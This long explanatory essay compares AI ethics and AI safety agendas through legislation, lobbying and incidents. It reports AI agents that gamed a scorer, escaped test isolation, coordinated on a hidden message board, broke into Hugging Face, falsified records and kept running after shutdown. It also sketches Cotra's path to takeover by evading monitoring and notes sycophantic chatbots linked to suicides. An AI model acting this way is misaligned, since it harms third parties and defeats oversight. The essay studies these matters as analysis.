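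Wiener returned a year later with SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Two weeks later Newsom vetoed SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have regulated software that helps employers hire, promote, discipline or dismiss people. It had passed the state senate 28 to 9 and the assembly 45 to 17, according to Law360's *Calif. Legislators OK Requiring Oversight Of Workplace AI*.

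Though these two decisions look like a swap of the kind the critics describe, Newsom's objection to SB 7 was almost the same as the one he had made to SB 1047. HR Dive quotes his complaint that SB 7 "imposes unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". In the same session he signed a law on price-setting by algorithm, listed in EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*. MultiState's *California’s Newsom Signs 8 AI Bills and Vetoes 3 Others* reports that state regulators also completed two sets of rules that year, on automated decisions and on discrimination by hiring software.

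The workplace bill returned in 2026 too, as SB 947. From July 2027, an employer who relies mainly on software to dismiss or discipline someone may use the result only if a person corroborates it with other evidence, such as personnel records or witness interviews. The employer must also give the employee written notice. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, this version leaves out hiring, promotion and independent contractors, which the vetoed bill covered. Companion laws forbid employers from using AI to read workers' emotions and require them to disclose when automation has caused a mass layoff.

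Newsom vetoed one ambitious bill of each kind and signed a narrower one the following year. How much each bill required of businesses seems to have decided whether he signed it.

September 2026 is another test of whether extinction risk distracts governments from present harms, because extinction was constantly in the news after Jacob Coxon resigned on the 8th. On the 9th Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which regulate the people who audit AI systems, and on the 10th he signed three laws on children's safety online. One lets families sue if a companion chatbot harms a child, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. On the 18th he ordered officials to speed up the audit laws and consider putting auditors inside the leading AI companies. On the 30th he signed SB 947 and 12 other bills, including one that stops hospitals from letting AI replace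 a clinician's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*.

The legislature had passed all these bills by the end of August, so the governor's decisions on them don't show how the alarm affected its agenda. The governor approved laws on present harms despite the alarm. He vetoed three AI and privacy bills that session over definitions, cost and feasibility.

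The same politicians often write both kinds of law. Jerry McNerney wrote SB 813 and both No Robo Bosses bills. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, had earlier proposed broad rules for automated decisions in work and healthcare, which the legislature put on hold in 2025. In the United States Senate, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal back a bill to make developers submit their most powerful models to the Energy Department, and another to keep AI companions away from minors. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) is critical of both bills but gives the second the best chance of becoming law.

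### Colorado gives up its duty of care

People who work on AI discrimination suffered their worst American defeat in Colorado. In May 2024 the state passed a broad law that would have required companies to take care that AI did not discriminate in decisions such as hiring and lending, to run a risk management programme, and to assess each system's likely effects. The governor, Jared Polis, signed it but asked the legislature to reconsider it. After two years of deadlock and delay, the legislature replaced the law before it took effect.

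The new law, SB 26-189, drops all three requirements, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026). Companies must tell people when software will materially influence a decision about a job, a home, a loan, insurance, education, healthcare or an essential government service. Someone who is turned down can expect a plain-language explanation within 30 days, and can ask to have false data corrected and the decision reviewed by a person with the power to overrule the software. Only the attorney general can enforce the law. The maximum fine is $20,000 per violation, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026).

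If the Dutch benefits affair had happened under Colorado's new rules, a parent who lost a benefit because of a model's score would at least have learned that a model was involved and could have asked for a human review. Colorado's 2024 law would also have required the agency to check in advance whether the model treated foreigners worse, but the new rules dropped that requirement.

Even the reduced law is in doubt. Elon Musk's xAI sued over the 2024 version in April 2026, and enforcement was still suspended in October, when the attorney general was due to hold a hearing on detailed rules. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, says the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

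Laws on discrimination have had a harder time than laws on catastrophes, but concern about extinction has played no visible part in that. A simpler explanation is that discrimination laws affect more businesses. Rules for automated decisions apply to every employer, landlord and lender who buys the software, so every business association has members who oppose them. SB 53 applies in full only to the handful of developers that train the very largest models and take in more than $500 million a year.

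### Washington's attempts to override the states

The main federal statute on harm from AI, the Take It Down Act of May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a complaint. Congress has passed nothing comparable on catastrophic risk.

In the same month the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most laws on AI models and automated decisions for ten years. This would have blocked enforcement of both Colorado's law on discrimination and any California law on catastrophic risk. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. In December 2025 Trump pursued the same goal through an executive order for a review of state AI laws. R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion*, which argues for deregulation, calls the targeted laws "onerous and legally dubious"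 and blames them on panic. The order's only named example was Colorado's law, and it required officials to leave child-safety laws out of the override they were to propose to Congress.

In March 2026 the White House published a framework that urged Congress to override state laws in favour of "light-touch" regulation. A student who had interviewed AI safety researchers protested in *An AI Threat Looms, and We Are Not Prepared* (The Progressive, 2026) that this would remove the little protection Californians and New Yorkers had against a catastrophe.

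A bill that appeared in June fits the critics' argument better. Kovac (2026), in *The Great American AI Act*, describes 269 pages of rules for powerful models that might one day cause a catastrophe, with nothing on software that already discriminates in hiring, housing and insurance. The bill would also override state laws that fill the gap. The consumer group Public Citizen listed eight kinds of present harm that the bill leaves out. Kovac opposes the bill and writes on a little-known site, but if her reading is right, the bill would use rules on future disasters to remove protection against present harms, as the distraction argument predicts.

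It hadn't come close to passing by the end of September. Although the news was full of stories about extinction, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections was a weak one on electricity bills, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

Most of this is deregulation that affected both kinds of law. But deregulation doesn't explain why present harms have fared so differently. Protections for children and against sexual deepfakes have advanced in Brussels, London, Washington and Sacramento, while work on racial and sexual bias has lost ground in nearly all the same places. Talk of extinction doesn't explain the difference either, because if it had used up lawmakers' attention, it should have hurt the deepfake laws as well. A more likely reason is that American conservatives support child protection and regard much work on bias as political.

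### Who lobbied for what

In October 2026, *MIT Technology Review* published the criticism that lawmakers pass industry-backed bills about disasters and that they neglect everyday harms. The lobbying record supports part of the first claim.

| Bill | Kind | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | Anthropic, a service workers' union | OpenAI, Chamber of Commerce, TechNet |
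| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Both | OpenAI | Business Software Alliance |
| California SB 7 and SB 947 | Present harms | California Federation of Labor Unions | Chamber of Commerce |
| Chatbot bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona | Present harms | Google | Some child-safety campaigners |

The industry split over SB 53. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* lists Anthropic among the supporters, and OpenAI among the opponents who wanted a national policy instead. Anthropic said the law would formalise what it and other AI companies already did, according to Semafor's *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks*. The law also adds a penalty. Nothing stops a company from abandoning a voluntary promise, but if it publishes a safeguard under SB 53 and then ignores it, it can now be fined up to a million dollars, which is a small sum for companies of this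 size.

The companies also got the bill they supported only after legislators had weakened it. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that legislators gave up provisions on safety and liability after the technology industry lobbied them. This is evidence of industry influence, but it doesn't fit the theory that companies use fear of extinction to get the laws they want, because here they were resisting the people who feared it. Some in the industry later went further. Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million from donors including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, chose Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, as its first target.

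SB 813 gives the critics a better case. Audits are voluntary under the two audit laws, but a company that commissions one may reduce its legal liability for harm, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. OpenAI supported both laws. Of everything in the Californian record, this comes closest to supporting the claim that firms use safety laws to escape liability. But the audits cover compliance with any state law on AI, including those on present harms, so the benefit isn't limited to disasters. The Business Software Alliance, which represents software companies, opposed the bills because it feared a separate Californian standard, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

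Companies have been at least as active in shaping laws on everyday harms. Early in 2026, legislators in six states introduced very similar bills on chatbot safety. The bills resembled a law Oregon had just passed, but five of the six exempted chatbots built into another service, which could exempt Google and Meta. The bills also limited who could sue. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* found that Google had publicly backed three of them. In September, McQue's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) described technology companies trying to write such rules to exempt some of their main products. If this is regulatory capture, it did not require arguments about extinction.

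OpenAI changed its position during 2026. On 9 September it urged members of Congress to "act now to pass foundational AI safety legislation", according to an email described in IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms*. It may have been alarmed by its own agents' actions that summer. It may also have preferred one national law to many state ones, as it had said when it opposed SB 53. Whether it supports a national law that leaves the states free to go further will help show which motive mattered more.

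### The accord of September 2026

Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The companies promised four layers of control: safeguards during training and use, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor and board oversight. The accord is one page long and, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, creates no new legal duties. It names dangers including cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems they should not reach. Trump called the approach "self-policing", and on the same day he ordered officials to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains.

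The accord comes closer than any other government measure to what Timnit Gebru had warned of. The companies will supervise themselves, its name promotes their product, and its list of dangers omits discrimination. That summer's warnings probably helped bring about the accord, but the people who issued them gained little from it, since a company that breaks its promise faces no penalty, and OpenAI had asked for mandatory rules three weeks before. There is also little reason to think that federal rules on present harms would have been stronger without the accord. This administration had revoked Biden's order and dropped fairness from its research goals 18 months before the accord, when hardly anyone in Washington was talking about extinction.

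On 4 October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. It is supposed to consult consumers and public interest groups as well as AI companies, and to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by the beginning of February 2027.

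## Incidents that both sides cite

In July 2026, two months before the White House accord, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. People who fear extinction and people who find that fear absurd both cite the attack as proof that they were right. They cite chatbots' conversations with suicidal teenagers and Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon in the same way. "Present" describes when a harm happens and "existential" describes how much it would destroy, so the words aren't opposites. A present harm could also make an existential catastrophe more likely.

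### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a site where developers share AI models and datasets. Early in July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw that it must use to retrieve a hidden string of characters. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off safeguards that it uses in its products. It relied on isolated virtual computers to keep the agents off the internet.

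OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents working on 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some of those 198 were impossible, but the agents rarely gave up. They found ways onto the internet and used a shared internal server as a message board. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93 per cent were among the 198.

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' records. Two came from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI that nobody can fully trust. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 joined the attack. Within hours the agents had a shortcut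 that produced the hidden string for any task. They believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had got the string, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

The agents did serious damage to Hugging Face's business, but of a familiar kind. They ran code on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also took over a customer's application on another company's platform and stored material in a stranger's account on a third. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with the company's public models and datasets, though on 16 July the company was still checking whether customers' data had been affected. Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised machines,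 replaced credentials and advised its users to replace theirs.

Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked its requests because these contained real attack commands. It used an openly released model instead. Richards and colleagues had warned that restricting open models to prevent a catastrophe could hamper work on present harms. In this case, such a restriction could have slowed Hugging Face's defence.

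### Cotra's reading and the case for ordinary failure

The Nation quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, as writing that the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was comparing it with the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier, when a single agent might alter a test or open an answer file. This time agents cooperated for days, and some sacrificed their own tasks to gather information for the group. They also worked on falsifying the records of their actions, and succeeded on a small scale in about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined.

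Cotra thinks another jump of this size could lead agents to keep themselves running secretly inside an AI company. At the end of August, she expected them to be capable of this in about six months. They might then recruit newer models and disable the monitoring. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the agents could gain control of the company, and governments that depended on the same systems would be exposed too. She didn't predict that all of this would happen within six months.

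Cotra's "50%" is an impression, since nobody knows how many steps a takeover would require or whether one is possible, and the later steps are forecasts. The investigators also found that the agents tried to deceive the scorer but only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. Many wrote out their plans in plain words that any human reviewer could have read. Cotra replies that agents this capable could have hidden much more if they had been trying to fool people, so the next warning may be harder to see.

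The opposing account starts from what OpenAI's staff did. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, list the warnings the company had before it stopped.

| Date | What staff or monitoring tools noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An agent using a message board and reaching the internet | Shut nothing down |
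| 27 June | Agents probing the internal network | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | Agents in control of the shared server | Took it offline, made partial fixes and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual use of credentials | Began stopping the tests, and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

Nguyen and colleagues write that there is no evidence the agents were uncontrollable, and that investigators who begin with the model's behaviour risk building OpenAI's defence for it. The law professor Klonick (2026) is blunter in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype*: "They escaped because someone left the door open."

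OpenAI's own findings support much of this. The company monitors the written reasoning of many of its models but had not switched the monitors on for these tests. It says they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It also found that the instructions and software around ChatGPT can make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its experiments, and no independent party has checked these figures. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company, took no payment, and agreed in advance not to examine the safeguards. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report.

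Weak isolation made the attack possible, but it doesn't explain why the agents carried it out. KTVU's *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* quotes the social scientist Hannes Cools, who stresses that people decided to switch off the safeguards, and the security researcher Colin Shea-Blymyer, who had never seen a language model act with so much autonomy in a cyberattack. They can both be right, since Hugging Face would have been protected either by better isolation or by a model that stopped when its task was impossible. Some agents wrote that the attack was wrong and took no part, but over 90 per cent of the 533 on the message board at the height of the attack joined in.

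An essay in Breakthrough Journal compares such tests to test flights, which push a prototype until something fails. The comparison is fair for the behaviour OpenAI meant to study. But test pilots fly over empty country, while OpenAI's test affected Hugging Face, which had not agreed to it.

The agents clearly acted against OpenAI's intentions, but this was a loss of control only if the company couldn't reliably stop them, and the evidence on that is mixed. Agents had a new message board running by 8 July, days after OpenAI's repairs wiped out the old one. When the company finally decided to shut the models down, it succeeded, although it found a copy still running on 29 July. For most of the summer, the people in charge either didn't understand what was happening or didn't try to stop it. The incident therefore can't show whether a much more capable system would defeat a determined attempt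 to stop it, and the argument that AI could cause human extinction depends on that.

The two camps described the attack differently. The Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter covered it under "Rogue AI Agents". Combs (2026), in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, reports that Timnit Gebru called OpenAI's announcement a masterclass in marketing and complained that the press was discussing rogue models and "not what OpenAI just did". Combs also quotes Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, from the other camp, who disagrees with Gebru about superintelligence but also blames OpenAI for its conduct. Chaudhry said that if a chemical had eaten through its container and spilled into a town, people would demand accountability from its maker rather than marvel at the chemical.

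Klonick concedes that the safety community can claim some vindication, but she thinks the existential framing leads lawmakers to the wrong remedies. Her example is the AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress proposed the day after OpenAI's disclosure. She argues that a power to shut down models does nothing about a company that disables its own safeguards. She would rather have incident reporting, independent audits, security standards for internal tests and liability for harm to third parties. By her own description, however, the bill also requires companies to report safety incidents, so the existential framing also led lawmakers to one of the remedies she wants.

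### Chatbots and self-harm

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of conversations with a companion chatbot from Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google, arguing among other things that the product was defectively designed and that nobody had warned families of the danger. In May 2025 a federal judge, Anne Conway, let most of the claims proceed and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused her son's death.

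Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but no one ended the conversations. OpenAI responded that he had been at risk for years and had got around its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. The claims of both parties could be true at once. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that a model's safety training can weaken as a conversation grows long.

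Chatbots learn partly from people's ratings of their answers, and people like to hear that they are right. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, found that all five AI assistants tested tended to go along with users' mistaken opinions. In people's ratings of pairs of answers, agreement with the user's existing views was among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred. A model that learns to earn such ratings will learn some flattery, which can be dangerous for someone in despair.

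On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to endorse users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signals that had limited flattery. Some of its testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the measurements and user trials looked good.

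Adam Raine died two weeks before that update, and Setzer used a different company's product. The research shows how training can produce a chatbot that goes along with a suicidal user, but it can't establish that this happened in either case.

Nate Soares told *The Guardian* in September 2025 that Raine's case contained the seed of a problem that would become catastrophic as AI grew more capable, because the makers had not intended the behaviour. The families' lawyers call ChatGPT a defective product. Whether the case also counts as a failure of alignment depends on what OpenAI was aiming for. If it wanted ChatGPT to do users good, then rewarding approval trained the wrong behaviour, just as rewarding a robot for seeing no mess may teach it to cover its camera. If a company mainly wants people to keep talking, a chatbot that achieves this is working as intended, and the fault lies in the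 company's aim. The difference mostly doesn't matter in product liability law, since a design can be unreasonably dangerous either way. Soares and the lawyers can agree that the evidence about GPT-4o shows both kinds of fault, since the training produced a tendency nobody had asked for and managers released the model despite a warning.

These deaths are a long way from extinction. A chatbot can flatter people without any plan that extends beyond the conversation. GPT-4o did nothing to stop OpenAI from withdrawing the update. When the company replaced GPT-4o altogether in August 2025, it was devoted users who protested, and OpenAI quickly restored the model for paying customers. Soares's argument also requires that developers will still be failing to produce the behavior they intend when their systems are able to resist correction, and these deaths are not evidence for or against that.

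### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic is known for warning of catastrophe, but its fight with the American government in early 2026 was about what the military could immediately use Claude for. The Pentagon had awarded the company a contract worth up to $200 million the previous summer. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, then demanded that AI suppliers allow the military to use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of people in the United States and for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved.

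The Pentagon replied that it had no plans to do either, and that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces used a lawful tool. Hegseth set a deadline of 27 February, and Amodei refused the day before. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary might use to sabotage American systems. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably retaliation for the company's speech. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

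Amodei defended the two limits on different grounds, neither of which depends on AI becoming superintelligent. He made an engineering argument about weapons, that current models are not reliable enough to kill without supervision, but he left open that they might be one day. His argument about surveillance was moral and legal. The government can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can cheaply assemble these scattered records into a picture of each person's life, for the whole population.

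People in AI safety could still treat the dispute as one of their own concerns. The Future of Life Institute has campaigned against autonomous weapons since 2015, and a military that lets machines decide whom to kill removes one of the checkpoints that Richards and colleagues rely on. Many in AI ethics saw the military use of AI as a present harm that had been neglected for too long. *Mind the Gap* (2024), by Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, had argued that the preoccupation with AI-made biological and chemical weapons obscured how armed forces were already using AI models to gather intelligence and select targets. Anthropic's limits don't fully address this concern, because Amodei's statement supported the use of AI for lawful foreign intelligence, and so the exception for surveillance did not protect people in other countries.

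Both camps can agree that the cause was a gap in American law, which had not caught up with what the technology makes possible. As a result, only a contract clause restrained the government on these two points, and such a clause is weak when a rival company is available. Within hours of the deadline, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon and said it protected similar principles.

The dispute is a problem for the strongest version of the distraction argument, because a company that constantly talks about future catastrophe risked losing a large customer over a present use of its AI. But it is only one company, and the stand was good publicity, with Claude rising to the top of Apple's US app chart that weekend. The case shows very little about extinction, since no AI system did anything unusual. It is relevant to a different existential catastrophe, a permanent tyranny that relies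 on obedient machines, but even there it shows only that a government wanted fewer limits than its supplier did.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes how such cases could lead to existential catastrophe without an AI takeover. Her paper *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) uses "decisive" for the familiar scenario in which a superintelligence escapes control and kills everyone or permanently ends civilisation in a single event. An accumulative catastrophe would build up from many smaller harms, none of which would threaten humanity alone. Together they would weaken a society's ability to recover until it collapsed after a shock it would once have survived.

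Her example is an imaginary "perfect storm" in which manipulation, insecure computer systems, surveillance and lost trust, economic disruption and rights violations all worsen for years. The harms make one another worse. For instance, fabricated videos make people distrust real news, and a distrusted government finds it harder to deal with unemployment. Then a cyberattack blacks out power grids on several continents, and weakened institutions cannot restore order or keep the crisis from turning into war.

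Invented figures can illustrate why the harms could matter more together than separately. Suppose a blackout becomes a catastrophe only if engineers fail to restore power within two weeks, the government fails to distribute food, and the victims retaliate against the wrong country. If each failure has a 10 per cent chance and they are independent, all three will happen in one blackout out of 1,000. Now suppose that years of insecure software, unemployment and fabricated evidence raise each chance to 50 per cent. All three will then happen in one blackout out of eight, so a fivefold increase in the chance of each failure makes the catastrophe 125 times as likely. If distrust causes several of the failures at once, they are not independent and the danger may be greater still.

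The three cases fit her list fairly well, but that doesn't show that resilience is falling. The attack on Hugging Face falls under insecure systems and the chatbots under manipulation, and the Pentagon wanted fewer limits on surveillance. Hugging Face closed the holes the agents had used, and OpenAI tightened its controls, so that attack may have left both companies harder to damage. An accumulative catastrophe requires harms to pile up faster than people repair them. Someone would have to measure that, for example by tracking how long hospitals or power companies take to recover from attacks.

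Critics can object that the idea stretches "existential" to cover almost anything. Unemployment, corruption and bad harvests also weaken societies, but nobody calls them existential risks. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord uses a narrower term, "existential risk factor", for something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, such as a war between great powers. By his definition, the manipulation and surveillance in Kasirzadeh's story would be risk factors, and only the final collapse would be the catastrophe. Even the collapse might not qualify, because societies have recovered from famine, plague and conquest, and a civilisation that survivors rebuild in 500 years has not permanently lost its prospects.

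Ord's vocabulary is clearer, but it doesn't refute her main claim, because a risk factor can deserve as much effort as the event that directly causes the catastrophe. Her two types are also less distinct than their names suggest. The accumulative scenario ends with a sudden attack, and Cotra's path to a takeover is gradual, with a company handing over one task after another.

The objection about permanence is harder to meet, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, David Krueger and colleagues, suggests one answer. Governments and companies look after people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did all that work, people could gradually lose their influence without any machine rebelling, and would then lack the bargaining power to win it back. Unlike a blackout, that loss would be permanent. By this standard, a present harm adds to existential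 risk to the extent that it weakens people's ability to reverse it. Mass surveillance of a government's opponents might do this, but the theft of four code repositories does not.

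## Whether to pursue one agenda or two

Mass surveillance is a present harm that could also make an existential catastrophe harder to undo, so a single campaign against it might serve both causes. Some philosophers and computer scientists want AI ethics and AI safety to merge, or at least to cooperate. Others in both communities fear that joining forces would weaken the cause they care about most.

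### One field for every kind of harm

The boundaries of a research field affect who gets hired, who gets published and whom politicians consult. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) therefore ask which definition of "AI safety" would be most useful. They would include any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, so work on biased hiring software would belong to the field as much as work on loss of control.

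Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three imaginary research communities. The first ranks projects only by how much harm they are likely to prevent, and sends politicians whichever experts know most about preventing harm. The second considers only catastrophes from future systems. The third considers any harm but accepts only the methods of safety engineering, such as listing the ways a system can fail and estimating how likely each one is. They expect the first community to prevent the most harm, because it never rejects a good project because of its subject or method. The community focused on catastrophes would pass over a cheap way to make hiring software fairer. The one limited to safety engineering would pass over philosophical work on whether an intelligent machine would seek power, a question that doesn't arise for bridges or aircraft.

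They also give reasons why the catastrophe community might do badly at its own task. Small and large harms can share a cause. A language model produces both hate speech and instructions for making bombs because its training text contained both. Researchers can check work on existing systems far more easily than work on systems nobody has built. Two teams could run almost the same experiment, but the community would welcome only the team that presented it as preparation for superintelligence. Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that a narrow definition of safety lets companies talk about safety while they resist effective rules.

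Someone who fears extinction may object that a merged field would neglect that risk. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that work on catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority. It would still come first if it prevented more harm than the alternatives, though they suspect it wouldn't.

The unrestricted community does well in this comparison partly because it can apparently tell which projects prevent the most harm. Suppose it can afford only one of two projects. One would save 1,000 lives by correcting medical software, and the other would lower the chance of extinction by one in a million. With 8 billion people alive, the extinction project would save 8,000 expected lives, so it gets the money. A sceptical committee member who thinks it would lower the chance by only one in a billion would value it at 8 lives. Nobody can show which estimate is right, so the merged field would repeat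 this dispute at every grant meeting, whereas two separate funds could pay for both projects without settling it.

A specialised community isn't necessarily worse than a broad one. A cancer hospital does no harm to people with broken legs if there is another hospital nearby. Harding and Kirk-Giannini make a good case that a country whose only AI experts studied catastrophe would be badly protected, but a weaker case that two specialised fields would do worse than one broad field. Most of their practical advice still holds despite this objection. They want shared conferences, funders who don't require applicants to mention catastrophe, and companies without separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. Researchers could share conferences even if the two fields were funded separately.

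Technical research on the two agendas has already partly merged. Bálint Gyevnar and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reviewed the mainly peer-reviewed literature for *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) and found a large body of safety work on practical faults in current systems, such as vulnerability to inputs designed to mislead them. They worry that people who doubt the extinction scenario will stay out of the field, or oppose safety measures, if they associate safety with that scenario. Silva and Oduro's count of conference papers supports the finding, but it also shows that safety papers rarely mention race, so even research focused mostly on current systems can omit much of what AI ethics covers.

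### Four questions in place of two labels

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argue that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" treat four separate questions as one. The table gives answers to all four for the Dutch childcare benefit model and for an imaginary government that uses facial recognition to permanently crush all opposition.

| Question | Dutch benefit model | Permanent tyranny |
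|---|---|---|
| How advanced is the AI? | Already in use | Already in use |
| How soon do the effects come? | At once | Perhaps over decades |
| How certain are they? | Well documented | Speculative |
| How extreme are they? | Ruinous for thousands of families | Existential |

The Dutch model is "near-term" in every row, the tyranny in only one. Jacob Coxon's fear matches neither pattern, because it concerns an AI that doesn't exist yet but that he thinks could kill everyone by 2030.

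Separating the questions helps people find out what they disagree about. A researcher who dismisses superintelligence may not object to thinking about the distant future but want better evidence. Someone who studies facial recognition may find she has colleagues in both camps. But answering the four questions doesn't settle which problem should come first, and funders may find two familiar words easier to use.

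The usual names for the two sides can also mislead. Bristow and colleagues point out that "near-term" can make people who work on discrimination sound short-sighted, although discrimination will be around for the foreseeable future. "Ethics" is a misleading name for one side because longtermism is itself a position in moral philosophy. Using "safety" to refer only to extinction implies that a biased police system doesn't threaten the safety of the people it singles out.

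University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'* recommends more work on the period between 5 and 15 years ahead because of the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, nobody can predict its effects well, and by the time the effects are obvious, it is often too late to change them. Research on this period might catch foreseeable problems while governments can still prevent them. This advice is harder to follow when some experts expect superintelligence within that period and others don't expect it at all.

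### Cooperation without full agreement

The two communities could also stay separate and help each other. Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh of Cambridge argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) that the two sets of issues are connected, and that researchers on either have good reason to take the other seriously. Engineers can make a nuclear warhead that explodes only when someone orders it to, and the remaining danger comes from the people and institutions that give the orders. If AI turns out to be similar, engineers working on control will need to learn from people who study how institutions misuse today's systems.

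Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, had argued in 2018 that the important split was instead between researchers who build AI for its intellectual interest and those who build it to benefit society. He thought people worried about either present or future AI belonged together in the second group. He recommended that they often emphasise present systems, because politicians and most AI researchers were more interested in those. That advice suited 2018 better than the period since September 2026, in which the risk of extinction has been widely covered in the news.

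Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher made a more modest proposal in 2023. They expected people to keep disagreeing about probabilities, and wanted them to assess how serious a particular risk is separately from the politics of who gains by talking about it. They warned that governments might otherwise manage neither kind of risk. This distinction would have improved the argument over Coxon's resignation, in which many people treated the commercial value of his claim as evidence about whether it was true.

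Bristow and colleagues find much common ground between the AI safety and AI ethics communities. People in both think technology companies usually don't take their responsibilities seriously. They support many of the same policies, and they worry that design flaws will be harder to reverse once AI is in widespread use. The main obstacle is that most people in AI safety think someone will eventually build agents that nobody can control, while most people in AI ethics think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. This disagreement affects how drastic a law each side considers reasonable.

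Even people who think superintelligence is a fantasy often want stricter rules. Newport, in *Superintelligence Is a Fairy Tale But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, blames AI companies for "reckless experiments" and wants them to follow common-sense safety protocols. An essay in Persuasion rejects the extinction scenario and also opposes a proposed treaty to ban superintelligence, partly because a ban might block new vaccines and other protection against real threats to humanity. The writer still wants independent experts to monitor, test and approve at least the more powerful systems. Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone could support that too. But the sceptic would presumably let a company whose model failed a test fix it and try again, while supporters of a ban would not let the company start building superintelligence.

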